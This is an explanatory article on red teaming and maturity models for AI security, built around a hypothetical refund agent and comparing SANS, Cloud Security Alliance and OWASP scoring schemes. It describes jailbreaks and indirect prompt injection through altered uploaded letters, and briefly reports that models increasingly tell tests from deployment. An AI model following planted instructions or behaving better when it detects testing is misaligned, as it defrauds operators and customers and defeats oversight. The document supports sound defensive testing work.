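# Red teaming and vulnerability assessment as measures of AI security maturity and robustness

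## What vulnerability assessment, red teaming, maturity and robustness mean

Vulnerability assessment and red teaming both test how well an AI system resists deliberate misuse. In a vulnerability assessment, testers search the system for weaknesses, mostly of known kinds, and grade them by severity. In red teaming, they act as an adversary and try to achieve a harmful goal. Both practices come from computer security, and both count towards an organisation's level in maturity models, which rate how developed its practices are. Concluding from a high level that the organisation's AI systems are hard to attack takes several further inferences.

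### A refund agent and its attackers

Suppose a retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent uses a language model to answer messages, look up orders, read documents that customers upload (receipts, photographs of damaged goods, letters from couriers), and issue refunds through a payment tool. The retailer allows refunds only under its returns policy, and refunds above $200 also need approval from a member of staff.

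Here, the AI system is the model together with its prompts, filters, data sources, tools and permissions, as the retailer deploys them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. The chip maker NVIDIA, in an introduction to its AI red team, uses a broader definition that also includes the processes that build a model, down to the store of training data.

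If the $200 refund limit is only in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), anyone who can get the model to ignore those instructions can exceed it. If the payment tool itself rejects larger sums, a misled model costs the retailer at most $200 per refund. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, recommends testing tool limits separately from the model for this reason.

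A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. The refund agent needs several threat models, and calling it secure has no clear meaning without saying which of them the claim covers. A dishonest customer has the chat window and a few hours, and wants money back for goods never returned. A fraud ring has the same chat window, plus thousands of accounts and software that generates variations on each attempt. An outsider might never talk to the agent, but could try to divert a refund by altering a courier's letter that an honest customer then uploads.

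The dishonest customer would try a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent. The outsider with the doctored letter would use prompt injection, which plants instructions in content the model reads to turn it against its user or operator. OWASP applies "prompt injection" to both and calls the planted kind "indirect", while *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) treats the two terms as near synonyms. The distinction is worth keeping because the person who plants instructions is typically not the current user, so closing the accounts of abusive customers would do little to stop the attack.

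### Three depths of testing

Security testers distinguished scanning from attacking long before language models. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes vulnerability scanners as tools that compare the software and settings on a machine with a database of known flaws and report the matches. Scanning is fast, but scanners often report flaws that are not there and miss flaws that are not in the database. They also rate each flaw separately, and NIST warns that low ratings can leave an assessor "falsely confident", because several minor flaws can add up to a serious one.

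A penetration test goes on to exploit the weaknesses, which confirms that they are real. The testers look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. They also learn roughly how sophisticated an attacker needs to be and whether the defenders notice. Testing takes skilled labour and can damage live systems. NIST thought that an annual test might be enough, with regular scanning in between.

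Harguess and Ward apply this ordering to AI, with the red-team engagement as the deepest of the three. In a vulnerability assessment, the assessors inventory the system's parts, including datasets, model versions, software libraries and interfaces. They check these against catalogues of known attacks, review the existing controls, and list the issues with risk ratings and suggested fixes, without attacking the system. A penetration test attacks only selected components, usually on a copy of the system, to confirm weaknesses and demonstrate what each would allow. A red-team engagement starts with an adversary's objective and permits any technique within agreed legal and ethical limits, often without the defenders' knowledge. It produces an account of the whole chain of events, including where the defenders could have caught the attack but did not.

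For the refund agent, a vulnerability assessment might find an outdated library in the software that opens uploaded files. A penetration test might show that the payment tool accepts another customer's order number. A red team told to get $5,000 out of the company could exploit both flaws and also wear down the employee who approves large refunds. OWASP lists approval fatigue among the things to test, since a human check that normally works may fail under a flood of urgent requests.

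The term "red teaming" has become much looser in AI than this. Bengio and colleagues define it as a systematic search by dedicated people, using various methods, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. They add that AI red teams often look for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. Under this definition, a retailer could truthfully use the term for a month of work by five specialists or for an evening in which one employee runs a downloaded list of prompts against the agent.

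### Robustness and the worst case

Bengio and colleagues distinguish reliability from robustness. A reliable system consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, while a robust system behaves safely across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to make it cause harm. Security testing needs a narrower definition, so robustness here means how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when someone tries to make it fail, under a stated threat model.

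A little notation shows how far apart the two can be. Write p(x) for the probability that the agent misbehaves on input x, where x may be a whole conversation with its attachments. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, p(x) is often somewhere between 0 and 1, and OWASP accordingly asks testers to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail. Then:

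- Average behaviour is the mean of p(x) over the inputs that ordinary customers send.
- Worst-case behaviour is the largest value of p(x) over all the inputs that the threat model lets an attacker produce.

If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and wrongly gives refunds in 20 of them, its failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Some contrived wording might still obtain a wrongful refund nine times out of ten. The monthly rate would not reveal this, because no honest customer would ever write that wording. Once somebody finds it, they and anyone they tell can use it as often as they like.

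The worst case also depends on the threat model. An attacker with more access, such as the ability to upload documents as well as type, has a larger set of possible inputs, so the worst case can stay the same or get worse but cannot improve. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its threat model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but failed attacks do not rule out worse results from untried inputs.

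Harguess and Ward ask for measures of performance under attack for much the same reason. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model's accuracy drops from 90% to 40% when testers make small adversarial changes to the images. Someone who had seen only the score on clean images would have no reason to expect that drop.

### Where maturity levels come from

Software maturity levels originated in military procurement. In the 1980s, software for the US armed forces was repeatedly late. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cites an unpublished review of 17 major defence contracts in which schedules averaging 28 months overran by 20 months, and no project finished on time. In 1986 the Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors. Watts Humphrey had just joined the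 institute from IBM, where colleagues working under his direction had adapted Philip Crosby's 1979 five-stage quality management grid to software. The institute and the MITRE Corporation turned the adapted grid into a questionnaire of yes-no items, such as whether a contractor had a formal procedure for estimating the size of its software. The Capability Maturity Model for Software followed in 1991.

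Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe its five levels:

1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
2. Repeatable: basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. Defined: the organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
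4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products in detail and controls both quantitatively.
5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving.

To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy every goal in that level's "key process areas". For example, peer review is a key process area at level 3, and defect prevention is one at level 5. Trained assessors use questionnaires, interviews and documents to judge whether the organisation has met the goals. The scale is ordinal, so level 4 ranks above level 2 but does not mean twice the maturity, and the steps between levels may differ in size.

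*CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (CMMI Product Team, 2010), a later model in the same family, states the underlying premise that the processes an organisation uses to build and maintain a product strongly affect how good the product is. For software projects, the reasoning is that a mature organisation catches mistakes early and wastes less effort on rework. As a result, its projects finish closer to their targets, results vary less between projects, and the targets themselves improve.

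The model's makers were careful about how much it promised. Paulk and colleagues write that it does not guarantee successful software, and they distinguish capability, the range of results one can expect from a process, from performance, the results a project actually achieves. They also concede that level 1 organisations frequently build products that work. Levels 4 and 5 rested largely on analogy with other industries, because the assessments Humphrey summarises, at 59 software sites between 1987 and 1991, found no site at either level. Some worried that contractors would embellish their answers, but Humphrey argued that well-run projects leave a trail of approvals and meeting minutes that pretenders cannot produce. This is a fair answer about faked processes, but it does not address the possibility that a real process produces a weak product.

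The premise is even harder to support for security. Schedules, costs and defect counts describe the typical project, which a steadier process does improve, but an attacker looks for exceptions. If better practices remove 95 of the refund agent's 100 weaknesses, an attacker who can easily find one of the remaining five is hardly worse off than before.

### Programme, test and system

A red-teaming exercise, the wider security programme and the system under test are three different things, and much confusion about AI security ratings comes from treating measurements of them as interchangeable. NVIDIA calls red teaming "a small part" of a working security programme for machine learning.

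| Object of measurement | Question | Typical evidence | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's programme | Does the retailer have sound practices, and does it follow them? | Policies, records, interviews | A rule requires a red-team exercise before launch, and a named manager must act on the findings |
| The testing activity | How thorough and realistic was the test? | Scope, methods, hours, testers' skills | Two testers spent two weeks on it, with uploads and the payment tool in scope |
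| The AI system | How does it behave under attack? | Outcomes of attacks under a stated threat model | The share of attack goals achieved, and the largest wrongful refund |

A maturity level belongs in the top row and robustness in the bottom row. Inferring robustness from a maturity level takes three steps, any of which can fail: from the level to a testing practice, from the practice to a test result, and from the result to robustness in use.

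The retailer may have a high maturity level without ever having tested this agent properly. Assessors look at a sample of projects, and Paulk and colleagues caution that the findings depend on which projects the assessors choose and where they draw the boundaries of "the organisation". The retailer's level might be based on its fraud-detection software, and another department might have introduced the refund agent a year later.

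Test results may not apply to the agent as deployed. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the filters that real inputs pass through. A test of the model alone leaves out the filters that might stop an attack and the tools, such as a payment tool, that make an attack worthwhile. OWASP also tells testers to report untested threats as findings, because readers will otherwise assume that a threat the report doesn't mention, such as an attack through uploaded documents, is not a problem.

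Even a sound test result can be a poor guide to what happens after launch. The retailer may switch to a newer model the following month. Attackers may have more time than the testers had, or may keep trying. OWASP notes that safeguards that hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth.

Uncertainty compounds along such a chain. If each of the three links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all three would hold only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is illustrative, but other probabilities would multiply in the same way. A broken chain also does not show that the agent is weak. A small shop with no security policy would rank at the bottom of any maturity scale, but if its payment tool refuses every refund above $20 and allows one per order, even the cleverest jailbreak would cost it very little.

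## How AI security maturity models turn practices into a level

How much a maturity level reveals about an organisation's testing depends on how the level is scored, and AI security has several scoring schemes. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), a review by a security vendor, counts five independent models published between August 2025 and June 2026. One, on AI adoption in general, comes from Accenture and the Software Engineering Institute, where the original maturity model for military software began. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one each, and OWASP published two. These last four all use the language of levels, but they rate different things and give red teaming very different weight.

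### Fifteen answers and two caps

The *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides AI security into three pillars. Protect covers defending an organisation's own AI systems against attack, Utilize covers using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and Govern covers policy, risk management and oversight. An organisation advances through five stages: Unaware/Ad Hoc, Reactive/Policy-Emerging, Defined/Risk-Informed, Managed/Integrated and Optimizing/Adaptive.

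The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) turns this into a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes. Each pillar has five questions, which the respondent scores from 0 to 5 by picking the description that fits best. The Protect questions cover the inventory of AI systems, the origin and integrity of models, the credentials of AI agents, adversarial testing, and secure development.

Respondents who cannot point to a document, policy or metric should give themselves at most 2, however good the practice. This makes a score of 2 ambiguous. For adversarial testing, a retailer whose website testers briefly check the refund agent once a year gets the same 2 as one with an excellent red team that writes nothing down.

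There are decent reasons to require documentation. Humphrey argued that a trail of records is hard to fake, and unrecorded findings are easily lost when staff leave. Still, the second retailer could go from 2 to 4 by writing up what its team already does, and the agent would be as easy to attack as before. In announcing the model, the SANS Institute (2026) says that a 30-person company at a genuine Stage 2 has a stronger security posture than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documentation. That is sensible advice about which rating to believe, but the announcement offers no evidence that the smaller company is harder to attack.

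Cycode also objects to self-scoring, because respondents must first report what AI they have and many don't know. It cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed visibility of their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval. It recommends leaving an answer blank unless a named person can produce the proof within one business day. Cycode has an interest in making this argument because it sells software that compiles AI inventories, but a retailer can't red-team an agent it doesn't know about.

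The pillar scores then go into a weighted total, in which Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30% by default. The Govern weight rises to 40% in the profile for government and defence and to 45% in the profile for education and research, so identical answers can produce different totals in different industries. Cochran also told an interviewer, in Strike Graph's *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026), that organisations can change the weights themselves. Anyone comparing two companies' stages would need to know which weights each used.

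Finally, two rules cap the overall stage. The Governance Floor Rule limits it to one stage above Govern, and the Minimum Pillar Rule limits it to one stage above the lowest pillar. SANS added the caps so that excellent threat detection, for example, could not raise the average enough to hide an absence of governance. The governance rule is nearly redundant as written, because the lowest pillar can never be higher than Govern. The Minimum Pillar Rule's cap is therefore always at least as strict, provided both rules round pillar scores the same way. The governance rule mainly helps managers see where to look first.

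### The red-teaming question, level by level

Question 4 in the SANS tool is about how rigorously the organisation tests its AI systems against prompt injection, model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times) and other adversarial techniques. The higher scores refer to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The right-hand column below gives examples of what the retailer might put forward for each score.

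| Score | SANS description, in brief | What the retailer might show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No testing specific to AI | A website penetration test that left out the refund agent |
| 2 | Standard penetration tests include AI systems, but without depth | An annual test report with one page on the agent |
| 3 | Basic imitation of attackers, and a mapping of defences to ATLAS techniques | Notes from three days of attempted refund fraud, with a table of techniques and defences |
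| 4 | A dedicated AI red-team programme, automated attacks in the software release process, and ATLAS coverage of every stage of an attack | A named team, and logs of the attacks that ran against each new version |
| 5 | Continuous adversarial testing, and automatic detection of new techniques | A service that attacks the agent around the clock and flags unfamiliar methods |

At each higher level, testing is more extensive, better organised and more automated. SANS does not specify, at any level, a maximum attack success rate (the share of attack goals that the testers achieved), a severity above which a flaw must block release, or a deadline for repairs. Suppose two retailers each have a dedicated red team, automated attacks and full ATLAS coverage. Both score 4, even if one team fails to extract a single wrongful refund in a month and the other succeeds on most of its attempts.

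There is a good argument for leaving test results out of the score. If a low attack success rate raised the score, the easiest way to improve it would be to hire weaker testers or give them less time. A red team that finds many serious flaws may be the best evidence that the testing is worth having, and penalising the retailer for those findings would discourage honest testing. But a score based only on testing activity doesn't show how the tests went.

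Other questions in the tool come closer to measuring outcomes. For AI features bought from vendors, an organisation scores 3 if it requires adversarial testing results, among other documents, before purchase, and 4 if it holds vendors to measured performance standards. SANS sets no equivalent standard in question 4 for the organisation's own systems.

Some Protect questions also concern measures that limit damage directly. Under Question 3, an organisation earns credit for giving agents access only to the tools and data they need. For example, a payment tool that rejects anything over $200 would reduce the most damage a refund agent could do, even if no one had tested it. But the score depends on how consistently the organisation restricts its agents and manages their credentials, so a limit of $20 and a limit of $2,000 could earn the same score.

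### The retailer's score, worked through

Suppose the retailer scores 2 on the red teaming question in the Protect pillar, 4 on the other four Protect questions, and 3 on every question in the other two pillars. The arithmetic below assumes that a pillar's score is the average of its five answers and that the total is rounded to the nearest whole stage. SANS states neither rule in the tool's public text.

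Protect then averages 3.6, and the weighted score is:

0.35 × 3.6 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.26 + 0.90 + 1.05 = 3.21

Suppose the retailer spends a year and a lot of money raising its red teaming score from 2 to 5, the top of the scale. Protect rises to 4.2 and the total to 3.42, but the retailer stays at Stage 3. Rounding down would also leave it at Stage 3, and rounding up would put it at Stage 4 both before and after the change.

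| Case | Protect | Utilize | Govern | Weighted score | Overall stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer with red teaming at 2 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 3.21 | 3 |
| The retailer with red teaming at 5 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | 3.42 | 3 |
| Red teaming at 0, every other answer at 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 3.72 | 4 |
| Protect and Utilize at 5, Govern at 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.95 | 3, because of the cap |

In the third row, an organisation that does no adversarial testing of its AI, but has documented, well-run practices everywhere else, reaches Stage 4. It ranks above the retailer, whose red teaming gets the top score. (If the tool rounds down, the two tie at Stage 3.) Each point on the red-teaming question adds only 0.07 to the total, because it is one of five questions in a pillar that counts for 35%. A point on any Utilize question, such as whether AI helps the security team sort through its alerts, adds 0.06. Readers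 can therefore learn very little from an overall stage about whether an organisation does any red teaming.

In the last row, the caps work as SANS intended. The weighted score of 3.95 would round to 4, but a Govern score of 2 limits the overall stage to 3. If the retailer had red teaming at 5 and its Govern score fell to 2, its weighted score would be 3.07, so it would be at Stage 3 even without the cap. But the cap would then keep it from reaching Stage 4, however much it improved Protect and Utilize.

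The caps compare one pillar with another, so they can't detect a gap within a pillar. Under the all-or-nothing rule of the 1990s software model, strength in one area could not make up for a gap in another, but with averaging it can. Averaging also treats all the steps on a question as equal, so going from no AI testing to a cursory penetration test counts for as much as adding a dedicated red team to basic exercises.

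Cochran's eBook does require some practices at particular stages. For example, an organisation must classify its data before it can leave Stage 1, and from Stage 3 every deployed agent must have a documented human owner. A similar requirement for adversarial testing would rule out the case in the third row, but the tool's only listed overrides are the two caps. Someone who wants to learn about testing from a SANS rating would do better to ignore the overall stage and ask for the score on question 4 and the documents behind it.

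### Indicators in the Cloud Security Alliance model

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) came out eight days after the SANS eBook and works on another principle. It has twelve categories in three domains:

- Foundational: governance, organisation management, identity and access, and security monitoring.
- Structural: the security of infrastructure, models, applications and data.
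- Procedural: assessing risks and providers, securing AI-assisted development and the software supply chain, compliance and auditing, and responding to incidents.

Its five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Level 1 has no indicators, because the Alliance defines it as having no AI-specific capabilities. From Level 2 upwards, each category has one to three indicators per level, for a total of 48 to 144. A tag on each indicator shows whether it applies to an organisation that runs models on its own machines, uses them through a cloud platform, or buys access from a provider. A retailer that only buys access can skip the indicators that aren't tagged for that arrangement.

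The Alliance calls the indicators representative and chose them because they distinguish one level from the next. Meeting one suggests that an organisation is probably at or near that level. For every indicator, a companion document lists the evidence an assessor should examine and explains in one sentence why an organisation that meets the indicator can be expected to have the level's broader maturity. One Level 2 example is "manual reconciliation across three sources". This practice is too clumsy to keep permanently, but it does suggest that an organisation has moved beyond improvising.

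This kind of inference works best when organisations aren't trying to meet the indicator. A company that reconciles its records by hand because its staff care about accuracy probably has other good habits too, but one that does so because the task appears in a published workbook may have none of them. The Alliance insists that the model is not a checklist, yet it advises organisations to identify missing indicators and build a roadmap for adding them. This is a reasonable way to improve a programme, but over time it will make the indicators less informative about what they are supposed to represent.

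None of the model's twelve category descriptions in the Alliance's guide mentions red teaming. The closest are application security, which covers guardrails and checks on inputs and outputs, and incident response, which includes plans for dealing with prompt injection. The guide covers scanning more directly. The infrastructure category includes vulnerability management for the machines that run AI, and the development category includes scanning of software libraries. These descriptions are summaries, and the individual indicators in the workbook may require more.

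The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a separate catalogue of security controls. The *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* explicitly call for qualified assessors, independent of the teams that build and run the system, whose methods include "adversarial testing where applicable". The independence requirement is useful, and the SANS red-teaming question lacks it, but "where applicable" leaves the organisation a good deal of discretion.

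The Alliance lists "is this particular AI project secure?" among the questions its model does not answer, and refers readers with that question to the controls catalogue and its questionnaire. Even those would only partly show whether the refund agent is secure, because organisations use the questionnaire to attest which controls they have implemented, and a filter against prompt injection can be present and still fail often.

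The Alliance also advises against aiming for Level 5 in every category, and says most organisations should not aim for it even in most categories. The step up from Level 4 is often large, and the reduction in risk often does not justify the cost. For many enterprises, the Alliance suggests Level 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories, with higher levels only where their use of AI requires them. Smaller organisations, or those new to AI, might start with Level 2 to 3. A company at Level 3 may therefore have made a sound decision about where to spend its money, and a customer who treats the level as a grade will misread it.

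Mogull (2026), the Alliance's chief analyst, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the twelve categories and the level definitions drew more than 600 comments and suggestions in public review. The indicators had not yet been through public review when the model came out. Mogull acknowledges this and explains that organisations needed something to use straight away. Assessors score against the indicators, so the part of version 1.0 that determines a detailed rating was the least examined.

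### OWASP's Verification domain

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment, from August 2025, is based on the foundation's older model for software security. It is the broadest of the four, with eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. It covers fairness and transparency as well as security. According to the security company Tripwire, the assessment's three levels range from ad hoc awareness to practices that are fully integrated and continuously optimised.

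Testing belongs to the Verification domain. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* lists security testing, requirement-based testing and architecture assessment as the domain's three practices. For the refund agent, security testing would include attempts to extract wrongful refunds. Requirement-based testing would check that the agent meets its stated requirements, including staff approval for anything over $200. An architecture assessment would examine the design and should reveal whether the $200 limit exists only in the system prompt. As in every domain, the criteria fall into two streams, "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve".

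Accounts of the scoring differ. According to SecurityCareers.help, assessors ask yes-or-no questions, and an organisation reaches a level in a practice only if it can answer yes to every question up to and including that level. If it meets all of Level 1 and some of Level 2, it gets "1+". *AI Inside* (Meucci, 2025), a set of slides by the leader of the OWASP project, shows answers worth 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, for no, initial, partial and full maturity. A retailer that red-teams its refund agent but not its other AI systems might have to answer no under yes-or-no scoring, but would get partial credit under the graded version.

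Under the yes-or-no rule, good work elsewhere can't hide missing tests, because assessors score each practice separately. They usually show the results side by side on a chart, so the organisation that reached Stage 4 on the SANS scale without testing its AI would have a zero for security testing. This profile is less convenient for a board presentation than a single number, but it keeps the testing result visible.

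The reliability of the profile depends on the style of assessment. In a lightweight assessment, assessors conduct interviews and review documents with little verification. A detailed assessment adds audit work to get beyond "paper compliance", such as confirming that risk assessments of AI models happen regularly and meet the intended quality. Assessors also collect data on success metrics for each practice. The evidence can include model evaluation reports, so a detailed assessor may see how the AI system performed in its tests, while a SANS respondent, who spends ten minutes answering, would not. The level still describes the practice rather than the system's performance. Tripwire also cautions that tools for adversarial defence are limited and fragmented, and that assessments without automation risk staying theoretical.

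According to Meucci's slides, the assessment evaluates how well AI systems align with ethical principles, security standards and operational goals, and its levels show how advanced an organisation's practices are. The scoring matches only the second description. OWASP has separate testing guidance and a verification standard for checking individual systems.

### Matching governance to the agent

OWASP's second model, from its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026), is a grid with a row for each type of AI agent and a column for each level of organisational governance. The colour of each cell shows whether that level of governance matches that type of agent.

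Reports disagree about the grid's size. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), an account of the launch talk, lists six agent tiers and four governance levels. Cycode lists nine tiers and five levels, which makes 45 cells. The larger grid is probably right, because the magazine describes the axes as extending to multi-agent and federated systems and to "adaptive automated enforcement", but omits these from its lists.

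Its six tiers are, in order, shadow AI, assistants built into a vendor's product, AI platforms connected to company data, agents that staff assemble without writing code, agents that write and execute code, and custom agents built in-house. A refund agent that a retailer built itself would be in the last tier. The retailer's marketing department might also use a vendor's writing assistant, which needs far less oversight. The grid allows for this difference by treating each workflow separately.

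Red teaming appears only briefly in the magazine's list of governance levels. Occasional red teaming and generic AI policies are typical of Level 1, "experimentation without guardrails", where nobody has defined how much autonomy an agent may have and nobody monitors it continuously. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and mandatory human approval of high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds live dashboards and a means of halting agents. On the SANS scale, basic adversarial exercises with a mapping of defences earn 3 out of 5. An organisation that tests for a few days a year could therefore get a middling score on the SANS scale and still rank as a beginner on the magazine's.

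Ariel Fogel, who co-led the OWASP report, told the launch audience to stay out of the red cells, where governance falls short of what the agent can do. An organisation in a red cell can invest in controls made for agents or cut the agent's permissions until its existing controls are enough. The retailer could do the latter by lowering the refund limit from $200 to $20, which would reduce the cost of a successful attack. This link to an agent's permissions makes the grid the most closely tied of the four models to a specific system, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on the refund agent would succeed.

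### What the levels describe

| Model | What it rates | How answers become a level | Where adversarial testing comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | An organisation's security of AI, use of AI for defence, and AI governance | Weighted average with two caps | One question in fifteen |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An enterprise's security programme for AI | Judgement from representative indicators | Not in the category descriptions; in guidance for a separate controls catalogue |
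| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | An organisation's AI practices, including ethics and privacy | All questions up to a level, or graded answers, for each practice | Security testing, one of three Verification practices |
| OWASP grid | The fit between governance and a particular agent | Position on two axes | Occasional red teaming is typical of Level 1 |

The designers disagree even about whether AI security includes how well a security team uses AI. Cochran included Utilize because about half the security leaders at the dinners he hosts call themselves AI sceptics, and he thinks that is too risky when attackers already use the technology. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves this out, as a worthwhile subject for some other model. The Alliance's choice is better for judging whether the refund agent can resist attack, because a retailer could raise its SANS score by buying AI tools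 that sort alerts from its office network, without making the agent any more secure.

A "Level 3" means little without the name of the maturity model and, in some cases, the weights, the style of assessment and the scores on individual practices. The four scales have no common unit, so nobody can convert a level on one into a level on another.

### The designers' case for rating programmes

One good reason for maturity models to rate organisations rather than AI systems is that security teams often learn about a system only after it is in use. The Cloud Security Alliance describes companies that have given every employee an AI assistant and approved several agent pilots, and where someone in marketing has just set up an agent platform over the weekend. Testing a known system, such as a retailer's refund agent, will not reveal the marketing platform, however thorough the testing is. A working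 security programme has some chance of finding the platform, giving it an owner and getting it tested.

Systems also change quickly. Mogull describes providers releasing new models and agent features on what feels like a weekly basis. At that pace, an assessment of one version of the refund agent soon goes out of date, but a requirement that the retailer test every new version still applies.

Security also depends on what happens to the findings. In Meucci's history of software security, organisations believed from about 2007 to 2012 that testing solved everything, then discovered that they could not repair flaws as fast as testers reported them. In the slides, a test report takes between a week and a month to get from a manager to the developers, and another two weeks to six months to reach the people who fix the flaws. If that happened at the retailer, even an excellent red-team exercise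 could leave the refund agent exposed for half a year. A rating that covers policies, ownership and repair can detect this kind of failure, which a test result alone would miss.

Cochran told Strike Graph that the organisations getting the most out of AI are usually those that already understood their own procedures, and that when IT or security departments make decisions in isolation, staff turn to unapproved tools. His model grew out of conversations with security leaders who had read the international standards but still "did not know what to do on Monday morning", as the SANS Institute quotes him. Unlike a list of successful attacks, a ranked set of practices gives them an order to work in.

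These are good reasons to manage AI security through a programme and to track how the programme develops. But the resulting level does not measure any system's robustness, as the Alliance fully accepts, and the arguments do not show whether organisations at higher levels suffer fewer incidents. Problems arise when people outside an organisation rely on its level. SANS promotes its model partly as a source of "audit-defensible evidence" for companies under scrutiny from regulators, customers or partners. Meucci's slides include a guide to judging AI suppliers that ranks a certificate from an OWASP maturity assessment above the supplier's own internal assessment report.

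The publishers also gain when organisations take the levels seriously. SANS offers advice and a training plan alongside the tool's results, and the Cloud Security Alliance has built a service for enterprise members on its model. These interests don't discredit the models, which are free to consult and whose publishers openly acknowledge much of what they leave out. But they do mean that outsiders will increasingly see the levels in sales material, which tends to omit those limitations. A retailer that buys its refund agent from a certified supplier learns something about how the supplier runs its AI work. It still needs to ask who has attacked the agent, for how long, with which tools and permissions switched on, and what they managed to get out of it.

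## How a red-team exercise on an AI system is run

A red-team exercise on an AI system starts with an agreement about what the testers may attack and should end with a retest of whatever the owner repaired. OWASP describes eight general steps, from setting objectives to checking repairs, and adds a detailed procedure for prompt injection, a term it uses to include jailbreaks. Suppose the retailer follows both before launching its refund agent.

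### Scope and threat model

The retailer first gives the testers four goals: get money back for goods they never returned, get a refund above $200 without staff approval, divert another customer's refund, and obtain another customer's address. It also picks two threat models, the dishonest customer and the outsider with the altered courier's letter. Imitating the fraud ring would cost more than the retailer wants to spend, so it leaves that threat out and records the omission.

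The testers then list the agent's tools, its data sources and every route by which outside text can reach the model. These routes include the chat window, uploaded files, order notes and replies from the payment tool. Order notes are easy to forget because they look like the company's own data, but a customer may have written the delivery instructions in them.

OWASP also wants testers to confirm that each control works in ordinary use before they attack it. For example, an honest request for a $250 refund should go to a member of staff for approval. If nobody checks this and a $250 refund later goes through during an attack, the testers can't tell whether they defeated the approval step or it never worked.

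### Choosing and tailoring the attacks

The testers begin with a base set of known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool. They check that the set covers the main known strategies, then set aside any attack whose success the retailer would tolerate. The retailer might not mind, for example, if a customer got the agent to write a poem. OWASP advises keeping the excluded attacks on file because an owner's tolerance may change.

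A general collection of attacks contains nothing about the retailer's returns policy, so the testers have to adapt the attacks. OWASP calls this a creative process and asks for attacks that would do as much harm as possible in the particular setting. Someone who has worked at a returns desk would help, since they know which false stories staff tend to believe.

Testers also need a way to tell whether each attack succeeded. For the refund agent, they should usually check the payment log, because the agent might say it has sent a refund without having called the payment tool, or refuse the refund after the money has gone. A person or another model has to judge other harms, such as a misleading statement about a customer's legal rights.

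Many testing tools can generate variations on an attack to check whether the filters still recognise it. Some systems fail only after many variations, but OWASP considers this only slightly reassuring. Attackers can get the same tools, so the extra difficulty mainly deters people who make no real effort.

### Running the attacks

The attacks should reach the agent by the same route as real messages, through the production filters. For the courier's letter, this means uploading an altered document through the retailer's own upload page, because pasting the same text into the chat window would test a different route. If the agent searches a store of policy documents before answering, OWASP recommends checking first whether the search returns a planted document, and only then whether the model follows its instructions. Checking these separately shows the retailer whether to repair the search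 or the model.

The testers run every attack several times, because an attack that works only occasionally is easy to miss. If an attack works on average once in 20 attempts, testers who try it ten times have about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

The test also has to look like real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They are mainly concerned with the most capable models, but the retailer could have the same problem on a small scale. If every test order belongs to "Test Customer 1", the agent may behave better than it would with a plausible name and order history.

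Finally, the testers send ordinary requests from honest customers. A filter that blocked every uploaded document would stop the altered letter, but it would also make the agent nearly useless. OWASP calls testing with ordinary requests "positive testing" and suggests running it with the same equipment as the attacks.

### Severity, repair and retesting

Suppose the exercise produces three findings:

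- One line of argument obtains a wrongful $40 refund in 3 of 20 runs.
- An altered letter diverts an honest customer's refund in 1 of 50 runs.
- A long conversation gets the agent to insult the customer in 15 of 20 runs.

The wrongful refunds should probably rank above the insults, even though the insults have a higher success rate. Under OWASP's procedure, a system fails if the owner cannot accept the harm, given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, so any attack that works from the chat window counts as likely. If the refund attack works 3 times in 20, a customer who tries it ten times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one wrongful refund, assuming the attempts are independent.

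The altered letter works less often, and the attacker must first get it to an honest customer. But OWASP warns against dismissing rare outcomes that do serious harm, and a diverted refund hurts an innocent customer. The retailer could still accept the risk if the diversion reliably triggered an alert and staff could stop the payment in time.

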